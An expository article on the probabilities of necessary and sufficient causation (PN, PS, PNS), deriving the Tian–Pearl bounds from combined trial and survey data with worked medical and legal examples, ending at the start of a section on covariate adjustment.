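# Bounds on the probabilities of necessary and sufficient causation, and their use in explaining AI models

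## What do the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency measure?

The probabilities of causation describe how likely it is that one event caused another in an individual case. Most studies report effects across a group instead, as when a trial of a painkiller measures how far the drug raises the recovery rate. A probability of causation could be the chance that one patient who took the drug and recovered would still be in pain without it. The three best-known ones are the probability that a cause was necessary for its effect (the probability of necessity, PN), that it would be enough to produce the effect (the probability of sufficiency, PS) and that it is both (the probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS). Epidemiologists, courts, policy makers and people who build AI systems all have uses for them. In *Probabilities of causation* (1999), the computer scientist Judea Pearl named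 programs that generate verbal explanations as a field where the difference between necessary and sufficient causes matters.

### Potential outcomes and consistency

Suppose a woman with a headache takes an aspirin and feels better within the hour. Let x stand for taking the aspirin and x' for not taking it, y for relief within the hour and y' for no relief. The potential-outcomes model, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman formalized in 1923, gives her two outcomes, one with the aspirin and one without. The event that she would get relief if she took the aspirin is y_x, the event that she would get relief without it is y_x', and the event that she would get no relief without it is y'_x'. In *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins (2009) point out that in this model both outcomes exist from the start, like her age, and taking the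 aspirin only determines which one is observed. Some statisticians reject this odd feature of the model.

The subscript in y_x means imposing condition x rather than observing it. Pearl derives potential outcomes from a structural causal model, a set of equations that fix each variable from its causes and from unobserved background factors. To find y_x, one replaces the equation that determines whether the woman takes aspirin with "she takes it", keeps every other equation and solves for the headache. In Pearl's example, someone who finds a garden sprinkler on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who switches it on learns nothing about the season. Similarly, P(y | x), the relief rate among people who took aspirin, can differ from P(y_x), the rate if everybody took it, because people who choose to take aspirin may have worse headaches to begin with.

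The consistency rule connects the two kinds of quantity by equating the observed outcome of a case that received x with its outcome under x. The woman took the aspirin and got relief, so y_x is true of her. Nobody can observe whether y_x' is also true of her. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

The consistency rule implies that a patient who chose a drug freely would have responded in the same way had an experimenter assigned it. Some methodologists therefore treat the rule as an assumption that the way people come to receive a treatment has no side effects. *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* argues instead that the rule is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals. In a structural model, the rule follows directly, because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else.

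### The three definitions

The **probability of necessity** is

PN = P(y'_x' | x, y).

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that, in a case where cause and effect both occurred, the effect would not have occurred without the cause. For example, when a worker who handled a chemical sues over an illness, the court must decide whether the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure. Under the usual civil standard, the plaintiff wins if it is "more probable than not" that the exposure caused the illness, which means a PN above one half if "caused" is read in this sense.

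The **probability of sufficiency** is

PS = P(y_x | x', y').

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect in a case where neither occurred. A policy maker needs PS to know what an exposure would do to people who are currently healthy and unexposed. Mueller (2021) gives an everyday example of PS and the probability of necessity (PN) in *Estimating Individualized Causes of Effects by Leveraging Population Data*. If you went to the beach and caught Covid-19, PN is the chance that you would have avoided it by staying at home. If you stayed at home and remained well, PS is the chance that you would have caught it at the beach.

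The **probability of necessity and sufficiency** is

PNS = P(y_x, y'_x').

The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the share of all cases in which the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. It doesn't condition on anything that has already happened, so it suits someone who has yet to choose, such as a patient who wants to know the chance that a treatment would cure them and that they would otherwise stay ill.

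PN can be 0 when PS is 1. In Pearl's example of a firing squad, a court orders an execution with probability one half. If it does, the captain signals and two perfect marksmen, A and B, fire together. If the prisoner is dead, A's shot has a PN of 0, because B's bullet would have killed him anyway. Its PS is 1, because when there is no order, nobody fires and the prisoner lives, but a shot from A would have killed him. A high PS indicates a process that can produce the effect, and a high PN indicates that no other process would have produced it.

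PN also depends on how one describes the effect, especially the time allowed for it. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of soldiers exposed to radiation in a weapons test, among whom 24 develop leukemia within 20 years, six of them in the last five years. If the radiation brought every case forward by five years, it contributed to all 24, but only the last six soldiers to develop leukemia would have been free of it at the 20-year mark without the radiation. PN for the effect "leukemia within 20 years" is therefore 6/24, or 0.25. A court that took PN for the probability that radiation played any part in a soldier's disease would underestimate that probability by a factor of four.

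### Why a perfect trial does not settle them

When a cause and its effect can each be present or absent, every case belongs to one of four response types, defined by its potential outcomes: whether the effect would occur with the cause, and whether it would occur without it. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* traces this scheme to a 1986 paper by Greenland and Robins. In *Unraveling Causality*, Suzuki (2025) calls the types doomed, causal, preventive and immune when the effect is a disease. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of cases that belong to the causal type, in which the effect occurs only with the cause.

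Mueller describes a randomized trial in which 40% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients recover. We assume the trial is so large that chance doesn't affect the result. The table gives two populations that would each produce these recovery rates.

| Response type | Potential outcomes | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | y_x, y_x' | 40% | 0% |
| Recovers only if treated | y_x, y'_x' | 0% | 40% |
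| Recovers only if untreated | y'_x, y_x' | 0% | 40% |
| Recovers neither way | y'_x, y'_x' | 60% | 20% |
| **Recovery rate if all are treated** | P(y_x) | 40% | 40% |
| **Recovery rate if none are treated** | P(y_x') | 40% | 40% |
| **PNS** | P(y_x, y'_x') | 0% | 40% |

The treatment has no effect on anyone in population A, but in population B it cures two patients in five and prevents another two in five from recovering. The other two probabilities also differ. Among treated trial patients who recovered, PN is 0 in A and 1 in B. Among untreated patients who stayed ill, PS is 0 in A and two thirds in B, where 40 of every 60 such patients would have recovered with treatment.

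A little algebra shows where the information goes missing. The treated arm reveals the combined share of those who recover either way and those who recover only if treated. The untreated arm reveals the combined share of those who recover either way and those who recover only if untreated. Subtract one from the other and the people who recover either way drop out, so that, as Mueller writes it,

PNS = P(y_x) − P(y_x') + (share who recover only if untreated).

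The trial gives the difference between the first two terms but does not determine the last one. More patients would not help, because no patient can be in both arms. The trial does limit the range of PNS. Everyone who recovers only if treated would recover in the treated arm, so PNS can be anything from 0 to 40%.

Adding observational data (the joint probabilities of causes and effects as they occur without intervention) to experimental data may still not determine PN, PS and PNS. Pearl shows this with a bet on a fair coin. A player wins a dollar for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess. Here x is betting on heads and y is winning. Anyone who bets on heads and wins would have lost by betting on tails, so PN is 1. PS is also 1, and PNS is one half, the chance that the coin lands heads. In a second game, a bookie watches the coin, ignores the bet and pays out on half of the tosses.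 The player still wins half the time whatever the bet, both in an experiment and in ordinary play. But the bet no longer affects the outcome of any toss, so all three probabilities are 0. One has to know the bookie's payout rule to tell the two games apart.

For most illnesses nobody knows the corresponding rule, so researchers use data to find bounds, the intervals in which these probabilities must lie. Writing about legal cases in *The Probability of Causation*, Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) say that statistical evidence can in general provide only bounds, though knowing how the causal process works internally can narrow them.

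### How the three are related

None of the three probabilities determines the others, but one equation ties them together:

PNS = P(x, y) · PN + P(x', y') · PS.

The proof requires only the consistency rule. PNS is the probability that y_x and y'_x' both hold. Every case either received the cause or did not, so PNS is the sum of P(x, y_x, y'_x') for the cases with the cause and P(x', y_x, y'_x') for the cases without it.

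In the part with x, consistency makes y_x the same event as y, because the observed outcome is the outcome under x. That part is therefore P(y'_x', x, y) = P(x, y) · P(y'_x' | x, y) = P(x, y) · PN. In the part with x', consistency makes y'_x' the same event as y', so that part is P(y_x, x', y') = P(x', y') · PS. Adding the two parts gives the identity.

The two weights generally sum to less than one because cases that had the cause without the effect, or the effect without the cause, get no weight. Such cases cannot be of the causal type. For example, someone who took the treatment and stayed ill is not a person whom the treatment cures.

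Suzuki's cohort, scaled here to 1,000 people, illustrates the identity. Because the cohort is hypothetical, we know how many people would fall ill with and without exposure to some hazard. Of the 600 exposed people, 234 fall ill, and 150 of these would have stayed well without the exposure, so PN is 150/234, about 0.64. Of the 400 unexposed people, 280 stay well, and 80 of these would have fallen ill if exposed, so PS is 80/280, about 0.29. Together the two groups contain 230 people of the causal type, so PNS is 0.23. An investigator would observe only that 39% of the exposed and 30% of the unexposed fell ill. The difference of nine percentage points equals the 23% whom exposure would make ill minus the 14% whom it would protect.

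### The match and the oxygen

A person explaining an event has a harder task than a court or a policy maker, because neither PN nor PS is enough alone. In the standard example, someone strikes a match and a fire breaks out. There would have been no fire if either the match or the oxygen had been missing, so both have a PN of 1, and a purely counterfactual test gives no reason to name the match rather than the oxygen.

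Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, uses the probability of sufficiency (PS) to distinguish between a match and oxygen as causes of a fire. In a room with no lit match and no fire, striking a match starts a fire if oxygen is present, which it almost always is, so the PS of the match is close to 1. In a room with no oxygen and no fire, letting oxygen in starts a fire only if somebody happens to be striking a match at that moment, so the PS of oxygen is close to 0. If matches and oxygen occur independently, the PS of each equals the probability of the other.

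Pearl's calculation only approximates these values, because he conditions on the absence of fire but not on the absence of the cause in question. The omission makes little difference for real rooms and matches, but it matters in his appendix, where two fair coins decide whether there is a match and whether there is oxygen. He reports a PS of 1/3 for each, while the definition gives 1/2. His 1/3 is the value of P(y_x | y'), which his 1999 paper called the probability of enablement.

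A variant from the same appendix shows that PS also differs from the effect of an intervention. In this variant, a single coin flip decides whether the match and oxygen are both present or both absent. Striking a match in a randomly chosen room starts a fire half the time. But a room without a match also has no oxygen, so striking one there never starts a fire, and PS is 0.

Sufficiency alone also fails. In his 1999 paper, Pearl considers a gunman who shoots and kills someone from 1,000 meters away. Shots from that distance rarely hit, so PS is low, and an account based on general tendencies would not identify the gunman as the cause. Pearl concludes that explanations must balance the two measures. That is correct but not enough, because the distant shot and the oxygen both have a high PN and a low PS, yet people blame the gunman and not the air. No fixed formula using only these two numbers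 can distinguish the two cases. Pearl proposes computing sufficiency given what is known about the particular event. The shot was sufficient given that the bullet ended up in the victim's chest. But the oxygen was also sufficient given that somebody struck a match, so someone still has to decide which facts to treat as background.

### Where the definitions came from

In 1748 David Hume described a cause as something without which the effect would never have existed, and in 1843 John Stuart Mill distinguished necessary from sufficient causes. The statistical question came out of workers' compensation hearings. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, recount that Robins, a physician who had co-founded an occupational health clinic at Yale, was repeatedly asked as a witness whether it was more probable than not that chemicals at work had caused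 a person's illness or death. He took biostatistics classes to learn how to answer and found that the mainstream literature excluded the question from formal discussion.

In 1989 Robins and Greenland formally defined the probability of causation. They proved that epidemiological data do not determine its value, even without confounding (a dependence between the cause a case receives and its potential outcomes), but do give sharp bounds, which cannot be narrowed without adding assumptions. They took counterfactuals as given. Pearl's 1999 paper derived them from structural models, analyzed PN, PS and PNS together, and worked out bounds and exact values under assumptions such as the absence of confounding. *Probabilities of causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) weakened those assumptions and found the narrowest bounds that experimental and observational data together allow.

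## How do experimental and observational data together bound these probabilities?

Tian and Pearl's bounds need two studies of the same population. A randomized trial gives the experimental data, P(y_x) and P(y_x'). A survey of people who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment gives the observational data, which are the four joint probabilities P(x, y), P(x, y'), P(x', y) and P(x', y'). People who take a treatment tend to differ from people who decline it. That difference is useful here because it carries information about how individuals respond, though it is also why medical researchers usually distrust such surveys.

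Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, illustrate this with an extreme case. In a drug trial, 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug might have no effect on anyone, or it might save a tenth of patients and kill another tenth. Suppose that in a survey of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, everyone survives, takers and avoiders alike. If the drug had no effect, a tenth of these people would have died whatever they chose, so the drug must save some people and kill others, and the patients must have chosen correctly. Suppose instead that all takers in the survey die and all avoiders survive. Then the drug saves nobody, because a person it saves would survive with it and die without it, and the survey includes no taker who survived and no avoider who died.

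### The linear program

Tian and Pearl wrote the general problem as a linear program, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns that must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the shares of the population in eight groups, one for each combination of the four response types and whether the case received the cause. In the labels below, the first digit is 1 if the effect would occur with the cause, the second is 1 if it would occur without the cause, and the third is 1 if the case actually received the cause.

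| Response type | Received the cause (x) | Did not receive it (x') |
|---|---|---|
| Effect either way | p111, outcome y | p110, outcome y |
| Effect only with the cause | p101, outcome y | p100, outcome y' |
| Effect only without the cause | p011, outcome y' | p010, outcome y |
| Effect neither way | p001, outcome y' | p000, outcome y' |

The outcomes in the table follow from the consistency rule. The eight shares are never negative and they sum to 1. The observational data give three more equations:

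p111 + p101 = P(x, y)

p011 + p001 = P(x, y')

p110 + p010 = P(x', y)

A fourth equation, for P(x', y'), follows from these and the sum. The trial gives two equations, one for each arm:

p111 + p110 + p101 + p100 = P(y_x)

p111 + p110 + p011 + p010 = P(y_x')

Each of these includes shares from both columns of the table, because randomization ignores what people would have chosen. The three probabilities of causation are

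PNS = p101 + p100, PN = p101 / P(x, y), PS = p100 / P(x', y').

Given actual numbers, any standard solver can find the largest and smallest possible values of each probability. To get general formulas, Tian and Pearl used a computer program that Alexander Balke had written for his 1995 doctoral thesis. It relies on the dual, a companion problem that every linear program has and that shares its optimal value. In the dual, the data affect only the sum to be optimized, so the corner points of the permitted region are the same for every data set. Balke's program lists those corners. Each corner gives an expression in the measured probabilities, and each bound in the formulas below is the largest or smallest of a short list of these expressions.

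Tian and Pearl published the formulas without writing out the proofs, but explained how to check them by enumerating the corners. A derivation by hand is longer but shows where the information comes from.

### Cases that received the cause

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, give such a derivation, although they strongly oppose using the bounds to choose treatments. They split the population by the treatment people would choose for themselves. In one of their examples, 49% of patients recover in the treated arm of a trial and 21% in the untreated arm. When patients choose freely, 70 in every 100 take the treatment and 20 of those 70 recover, while 10 of the 30 who decline it recover.

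Based on the trial, 21 of the 100 patients would recover if nobody were treated. Ten of them are decliners, who recovered without treatment in the survey, so the other 11 must be among the 70 takers. The remaining 59 takers would stay ill without treatment. This calculation needs both studies, because the survey has no untreated takers and the trial did not record which of its untreated patients would have taken the treatment.

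In symbols, the cases that would lack the effect without the cause divide into those that received the cause and those that did not. In the second group, consistency makes y'_x' the same event as y'. Therefore

P(y'_x', x) = P(y'_x') − P(x', y').

Consistency also gives P(y_x, x) = P(x, y), because we observe takers' outcomes under treatment. So among the 70 takers, 20 recover with treatment and 59 would stay ill without it. PN depends on how many of the 20 are also among the 59, and neither study measures this.

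The limits on such an overlap are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller group. It also cannot be smaller than the two groups' combined size minus the size of the population they share. Since 20 and 59 add up to 79 and there are only 70 takers, at least nine takers are in both groups. At most 20 are. In general,

P(y_x, y'_x', x) ≥ max{0, P(x, y) + P(y'_x') − P(x', y') − P(x)}

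P(y_x, y'_x', x) ≤ min{P(x, y), P(y'_x') − P(x', y')}.

The long expression in the first line simplifies. P(x, y) − P(x) equals −P(x, y'), and P(x, y') and P(x', y') add up to P(y'), which leaves P(y'_x') − P(y'), or equivalently P(y) − P(y_x'). Dividing this lower limit by P(x, y) gives the lower bound on the probability of necessity:

PN ≥ max{0, [P(y) − P(y_x')] / P(x, y)}

Dividing the upper limit in the same way gives the upper bound:

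PN ≤ min{1, [P(y'_x') − P(x', y')] / P(x, y)}.

In the example, PN is between 9/20, or 0.45, and 1.

In the lower limit, P(y) − P(y_x') is the amount by which the recovery rate would fall if nobody took the treatment. In the example, recoveries would fall from 30 to 21 per 100 people. Those who declined the treatment would be unaffected, so the net loss of nine must come from takers who recovered because of it. There would be more than nine such takers if the treatment also kept some other takers from recovering.

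Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, reach the same bounds by a shorter algebraic route. They expand P(y'_x') over the four combinations of cause and effect that a survey can record. Consistency settles the two combinations without the cause, which leaves

P(y'_x') = P(x', y') + P(x, y) · PN + P(x, y') · q,

where q is the share of takers who stayed ill and would also have stayed ill without the treatment. The data do not determine q. Setting it to 1 gives the lower limit for PN and setting it to 0 gives the upper one, unless PN reaches 0 or 1 first.

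Neither route uses P(y_x), the result of the trial's treated arm. Dawid and colleagues point out that a control group and a survey are enough to bound PN. This matters when giving people the suspected cause would be unethical.

### Cases that did not receive the cause

The same steps give PS. If everybody were treated, 49 of the 100 patients would recover. Twenty of those 49 are takers, so 29 of the 30 decliners would recover with treatment and one would not. The survey shows that 20 of the 30 decliners stay ill without treatment. At least 19 of these 20, and possibly all of them, would have recovered with it, so PS is between 0.95 and 1.

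In general, P(y_x, x') = P(y_x) − P(x, y) and P(y'_x', x') = P(x', y'). Fréchet bounds on the overlap, divided by P(x', y'), give

PS ≥ max{0, [P(y_x) − P(y)] / P(x', y')}

PS ≤ min{1, [P(y_x) − P(x, y)] / P(x', y')}.

PS therefore needs only the treated arm of the trial, together with the survey.

### Adding the two groups

PNS is the proportion of all people, both takers and decliners, who would recover only if treated. In the example, that group includes 9 to 20 takers and 19 to 20 decliners in every 100 people. The total is 28 to 40, so PNS is between 0.28 and 0.40.

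The general lower limit is the sum of the two groups' lower limits:

max{0, P(y) − P(y_x')} + max{0, P(y_x) − P(y)}.

Each part is the larger of two terms, so the sum is the largest of the four totals that one can form by taking one term from each part:

PNS ≥ max{P(y) − P(y_x'), P(y_x) − P(y_x'), P(y_x) − P(y), 0}.

The upper limits combine in the same way, except that we take the smallest of the four totals. The table lists these totals with their values in the example. K stands for P(x, y) + P(x', y'), the share of cases in which cause and effect are both present or both absent.

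| Limit for cases with the cause | Limit for cases without the cause | Total |
|---|---|---|
| P(x, y) = 0.20 | P(x', y') = 0.20 | K = 0.40 |
| P(x, y) = 0.20 | P(y_x) − P(x, y) = 0.29 | P(y_x) = 0.49 |
| P(y'_x') − P(x', y') = 0.59 | P(x', y') = 0.20 | P(y'_x') = 0.79 |
| P(y'_x') − P(x', y') = 0.59 | P(y_x) − P(x, y) = 0.29 | P(y_x) + P(y'_x') − K = 0.88 |

Hence

PNS ≤ min{P(y_x), P(y'_x'), K, P(y_x) + P(y'_x') − K}.

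These limits on PNS, together with those on PN and PS, are the Tian–Pearl bounds.

### Why the bounds are sharp

Adding two upper limits always gives a valid upper limit, but it can be too high if the two groups cannot reach their limits at the same time. The trial's equations seem to create this problem because each mixes cases that received the cause with cases that did not.

The mixing disappears once the survey is taken into account. Subtracting p110 + p010 = P(x', y) from the equation for the untreated arm leaves

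p111 + p011 = P(y_x') − P(x', y),

which contains only cases that received the cause. Subtracting p111 + p101 = P(x, y) from the equation for the treated arm leaves

p110 + p100 = P(y_x) − P(x, y),

which contains only cases that did not. Each group now has four unknown shares and three equations of its own, so one share remains free in each. One can take p101 as the free share among cases with the cause and p100 as the free share among cases without it. No equation connects the two, so both can be at their upper limits together, or both at their lower limits.

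Once p101 and p100 have values within their Fréchet bounds, the other six shares follow by subtraction, and none is negative. A structural causal model with these shares needs one unobserved background factor with eight possible values, one for each group. This factor determines whether a case receives the cause and what its outcome would be under either condition. The model reproduces the trial and the survey exactly. Every value in the intervals, including the ends, is therefore attainable, so narrowing the bounds requires more data or further assumptions.

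In *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, Shu and Li (2026) prove a lemma that the groups are independent and use it to derive sharp bounds for causes and effects with more than two values. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives closed formulas for this case.

### What each kind of data gives alone

The table shows how the two studies contribute in Dawid and Senn's example.

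| | Survey alone | Trial alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNS | 0 to 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.49 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| PN | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.45 to 1 |
| PS | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 |

A survey alone gives no information about how takers would have fared without the treatment, or decliners with it. The takers who recovered might all owe their recovery to the treatment, or none of them might, so PN can be anything from 0 to 1. The same goes for PS. The survey does rule out takers who stayed ill and decliners who recovered as people who recover only if treated. This gives the only bound available from observational data:

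0 ≤ PNS ≤ P(x, y) + P(x', y').

A trial alone puts Fréchet bounds on the whole population:

max{0, P(y_x) − P(y_x')} ≤ PNS ≤ min{P(y_x), P(y'_x')}.

Except in edge cases, the trial alone does not bound PN or PS, which concern people who made a particular choice and then had a particular outcome. The trial includes such people but does not identify them. Its results would be the same whether the takers who recover all need the treatment or would all recover without it. One exception is when nobody in the untreated arm recovers, in which case PN must be 1.

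In this example, the combined interval for PNS is the overlap of the other two intervals. Combining the data often gives a narrower interval than the overlap, because some terms in the formulas, such as P(y) − P(y_x'), need both studies. Mueller and Pearl describe a drug for a deadly disease whose trial results are the same for men and women apart from rounding. In the trial, 49% survive with the drug and 21% without it. In a survey, 70 of every 100 men take the drug and 49 of them survive, while 21 of the 30 who decline it survive. For men, the trial alone puts PNS between 0.28 and 0.49 and the survey alone puts it between 0 and 0.58, so the overlap is the same as the trial's interval. Using both studies in the formulas gives a PNS of exactly 0.49.

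If nobody took the drug, 21 of 100 men would survive. The 21 men who declined it and lived already make up that total, so no taker would have survived without it, and the drug saved all 49 takers who lived. If everyone took it, 49 men would survive. The surviving takers already make up that total, so the drug would have killed the 21 decliners who lived. Among women, 70 of 100 also take the drug, but only about 19 of them survive, while 21 of the 30 decliners do. The same reasoning shows that the drug saves about 28 women in 100 and harms none. An average benefit of 28 percentage points is therefore compatible both with a drug that is safe for everyone and with one that would kill about a fifth of people if everyone took it.

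Mueller and Pearl chose these numbers to get exact answers, which real data will rarely give. Dawid and Senn work out when the interval for PNS shrinks to a point. For this to happen, both those who chose the drug and those who declined it must have one option, taking the drug or not, under which everyone in that group would have the same outcome. In the example, every man who declined the drug would have died if he had taken it, and patients would need remarkable knowledge of their own bodies to choose that well.

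### The drug lawsuit

Tian and Pearl apply the bounds to an invented court case. Mr. A took a drug to relieve a symptom of his disease and died. His family sues the manufacturer, which cites a trial in which 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. The family replies that the trial covers all patients, while Mr. A was one of those who chose the drug and died. They produce a survey of patients who decided for themselves whether to take the drug, in which 2 of every 1,000 users and 28 of every 1,000 non-users died. The manufacturer objects that the survey is biased and that speculation about what would have happened without the drug is metaphysics.

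Together, the two studies show that the drug killed Mr. A, although the survey alone seems to help the manufacturer because users died far less often than non-users. The survey has equal numbers of users and non-users, so a group of 2,000 patients would include 1,000 of each. According to the trial, 14 per 1,000 would die if none of them took the drug, or 28 in all. In the survey, 28 of the 1,000 non-users died. They account for all 28 deaths, so none of the users would have died without the drug. Two users did die, and both would have lived if they had not taken it, so PN is 1.

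The formula gives the same answer. P(y) is 30/2,000, or 0.015, P(y_x') is 0.014, and P(x, y) is 2/2,000, or 0.001. The lower limit for PN is therefore (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1.

The trial alone would lead to a very different conclusion. A common measure, the excess risk ratio, divides the extra risk by the total risk with the drug: (0.016 − 0.014)/0.016 = 0.125. An expert who took this for the probability that the drug killed Mr. A would put it at one in eight, well short of "more probable than not". In the group of 2,000, 32 patients would die if everyone took the drug and 28 if nobody did, so the excess is 4 of 32. But only 2 of those 32 deaths would be among users. The other 30 would be among people who actually avoid the drug, 28 of whom die without it. Tian and Pearl suggest that terminally ill patients avoid the drug. The trial assigns these patients to both arms, where their deaths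 far outnumber the few that the drug causes. Mr. A chose the drug, so he was not one of them. The excess risk ratio is a valid lower limit for PN when there is no confounding, but the confounding here is strong.

The data give only ranges for the other two probabilities, PS and PNS. If everyone took the drug, 32 of the 2,000 people would die. Two of them are users, so 30 of the 1,000 non-users would die with the drug. Without it, 972 non-users survive. Since there are only 1,000 non-users, between 2 and 30 of them would both die with the drug and survive without it. PS is therefore between 2/972 and 30/972, or about 0.002 and 0.031. Adding the two users whom the drug killed gives 4 to 32 people in 2,000 who would die only if they took the drug, so PNS is between 0.002 and 0.016.

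PS matters to a second character, Mr. B, who has so far avoided the drug and survived, and now wonders whether to start taking it. He sees that only 2 in 1,000 users died and thinks a 0.2% risk is worth taking. His doctor might instead refer him to the trial, where 1.6% of treated patients died. Neither figure applies to Mr. B, because he has survived without the drug. His risk is PS, which is between 0.2% and 3.1%. The upper bound is more than 15 times his own estimate and almost twice the trial's. Measuring PS directly would require a trial that gives the drug to a random sample of non-users like him.

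PN is 1 only because the death rate in the untreated arm, P(y_x'), exactly equals the share of all patients who both avoid the drug and die, P(x', y). The aspirin example of Dawid and colleagues has the same kind of match. In their trial, 12% of patients recover without aspirin, and in their survey, 12% of the population decline aspirin and recover, so everyone who took aspirin and recovered did so because of the aspirin. The lawsuit result is also very sensitive to small changes in the figures, even apart from sampling error. If the untreated arm had 15 deaths per 1,000 instead of 14, PN could be anything from 0 to 1.

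### How much a survey can add

Ang Li and Pearl asked in 2022 whether someone who already has a trial should pay for a survey as well. Before the survey, the recovery rate P(y) is unknown, but the trial confines it to a range. They treat every value in that range as equally likely and compute how far the lower limit for PNS would rise on average. The answer is

m² / min{P(y_x) + P(y_x'), P(y'_x) + P(y'_x')},

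where m is the smallest of the four probabilities in the denominator. The expected gain is largest, at 0.25, when half the cases have the effect in each arm. It is small when the outcome is nearly certain in either arm. In one of their invented examples, 10% of customers buy a car when offered a discount and 90% buy without it. The expected gain is 0.01, and they advise against the survey.

The assumption that all values are equally likely is made for convenience and may be far too optimistic. Shu and Li point out that observational data add nothing when people's choices are independent of their response types. If people choose almost at random, a survey will hardly narrow the bounds, even if the formula predicts that it will.

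Li and Pearl's other example is a vaccine. In the trial, 53% of vaccinated people and 48% of unvaccinated people escape infection, which puts PNS between 0.05 and 0.52. In a survey, 14% of people are vaccinated and escape infection, 30% are vaccinated and infected, 6% are unvaccinated and escape infection, and 50% are unvaccinated and infected. Combining the two studies narrows the bounds on PNS to 0.33 and 0.41. Li and Pearl conclude that the vaccine is effective, because at least 33% of people would escape infection if vaccinated and be infected if not.

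That conclusion leaves out the people who would be infected *because* they were vaccinated. Their share equals PNS minus 0.05, the difference between the two arms, so it lies between 28% and 36%. A company that quoted PNS without disclosing this share would mislead its customers.

The survey's overall infection rate of 80% is also odd, because the trial implies that only about half of people would be infected if everyone were vaccinated, or if no one were. Taken at face value, this means that a large part of the population chose the option that was worse for them. If real studies gave such numbers, a likelier explanation would be that they took place at different stages of an epidemic, in which case the bounds would not apply.

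### Whether the two studies describe the same population

Every step of the derivation subtracts a survey figure from a trial figure, which makes sense only if both studies sampled the same population. Tian and Pearl justify this by arguing that P(y_x) and P(y_x') are features of the population, so they have the same values in the survey group, where nobody measured them. The consistency rule must also hold across the studies.

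The data allow a partial check. Everyone who took the treatment and recovered would also recover if everyone were treated, and everyone who took it and stayed ill would still be ill. Therefore

P(x, y) ≤ P(y_x) ≤ 1 − P(x, y'),

and similarly

P(x', y) ≤ P(y_x') ≤ 1 − P(x', y').

Two studies are incompatible if they violate either condition by more than chance can explain. Satisfying both conditions is only weak evidence that the studies are compatible, because the conditions can allow a wide range of results. In Dawid and Senn's example, any recovery rate between 10% and 80% in the untreated arm would satisfy them. The vaccine figures also satisfy both.

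Dawid and Senn doubt that the requirement is ever met in medicine. The bounds need the mix of people who would choose each treatment to be the same in the trial, in the survey and among the patients to whom one applies the result, but trials select patients by strict criteria. They cite the TARGET study of patients with osteoarthritis, in which some centers compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The two halves of the study had nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed in important ways at the start, and the outcomes of patients who received lumiracoxib also differed between the halves. A trial and a survey will usually have less in common than the two halves of TARGET did.

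Mueller and Pearl concede much of this in a footnote. They write that taking part in a study creates fears and expectations that affect patients' responses, and that trials select subjects by health. They add that combining experimental and observational studies in practice requires more elaborate methods to correct for both problems.

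## When can a causal probability be replaced by a conditional one?

Many investigators have a survey but no trial. Nobody may assign people at random to inhale asbestos, for instance, so researchers compare workers who inhaled it with people who did not. The resulting figures are conditional probabilities, and on their own they put no limits on PN or PS. To get further, researchers often assume **exogeneity**, which means that the rates in the survey equal the rates that an experiment would give:

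P(y_x) = P(y | x) and P(y_x') = P(y | x').

A conditional probability can replace a causal one when each potential outcome, taken separately, is independent of whether the case received the cause. Epidemiologists call this condition "no confounding", and some statisticians call it weak ignorability.

### Why observed rates differ from causal ones

P(y_x) is an average over everybody, including people who went without the cause:

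P(y_x) = P(x) · P(y | x) + P(x') · P(y_x | x').

A survey gives every term except P(y_x | x'), the proportion of people not exposed to the cause who would have had the effect if exposed. Under the assumption of exogeneity, we can replace this term with P(y | x), the proportion of exposed people who had the effect. The replacement is wrong if the two groups would have responded differently to exposure.

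Suppose 1,000 people have headaches, half of them severe and half mild, and the people with severe headaches are more likely to take aspirin.

| Headache | Took aspirin | Of these, got relief | Took none | Of these, got relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| **All** | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 210 (42%) |

Aspirin takers do better than non-takers by 40 percentage points, both among people with severe headaches and among people with mild ones. In the whole population they do better by only 16 points, because most takers have severe headaches, which are harder to relieve.

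If severity is the only thing that influences both the choice and the outcome, exogeneity holds within each row of the table although it fails for the total. We can then work out what a trial would show. If everyone took aspirin, 50% of the severe half and 90% of the mild half would get relief, or 70% overall. If nobody did, the figures would be 10% and 50%, or 30% overall. The general version of this calculation is the adjustment formula, in which z stands for a level of the measured covariates:

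P(y_x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z).

Its proof starts by writing P(y_x) as the average of P(y_x | z) over the levels of z, weighted by P(z). Exogeneity within each level makes P(y_x | z) equal to P(y_x | x, z), which equals P(y | x, z) by consistency. The ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) averages the same rates but weights them by P(z | x). In the example, severe headaches get a weight of 80%, their share among takers, instead of 50%, their share in the population.

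The formula applies only if every level of z includes some people with the cause and some without it. If everyone with a severe headache took aspirin, the survey would have no data on how such people fare without it.

### Which covariates are enough

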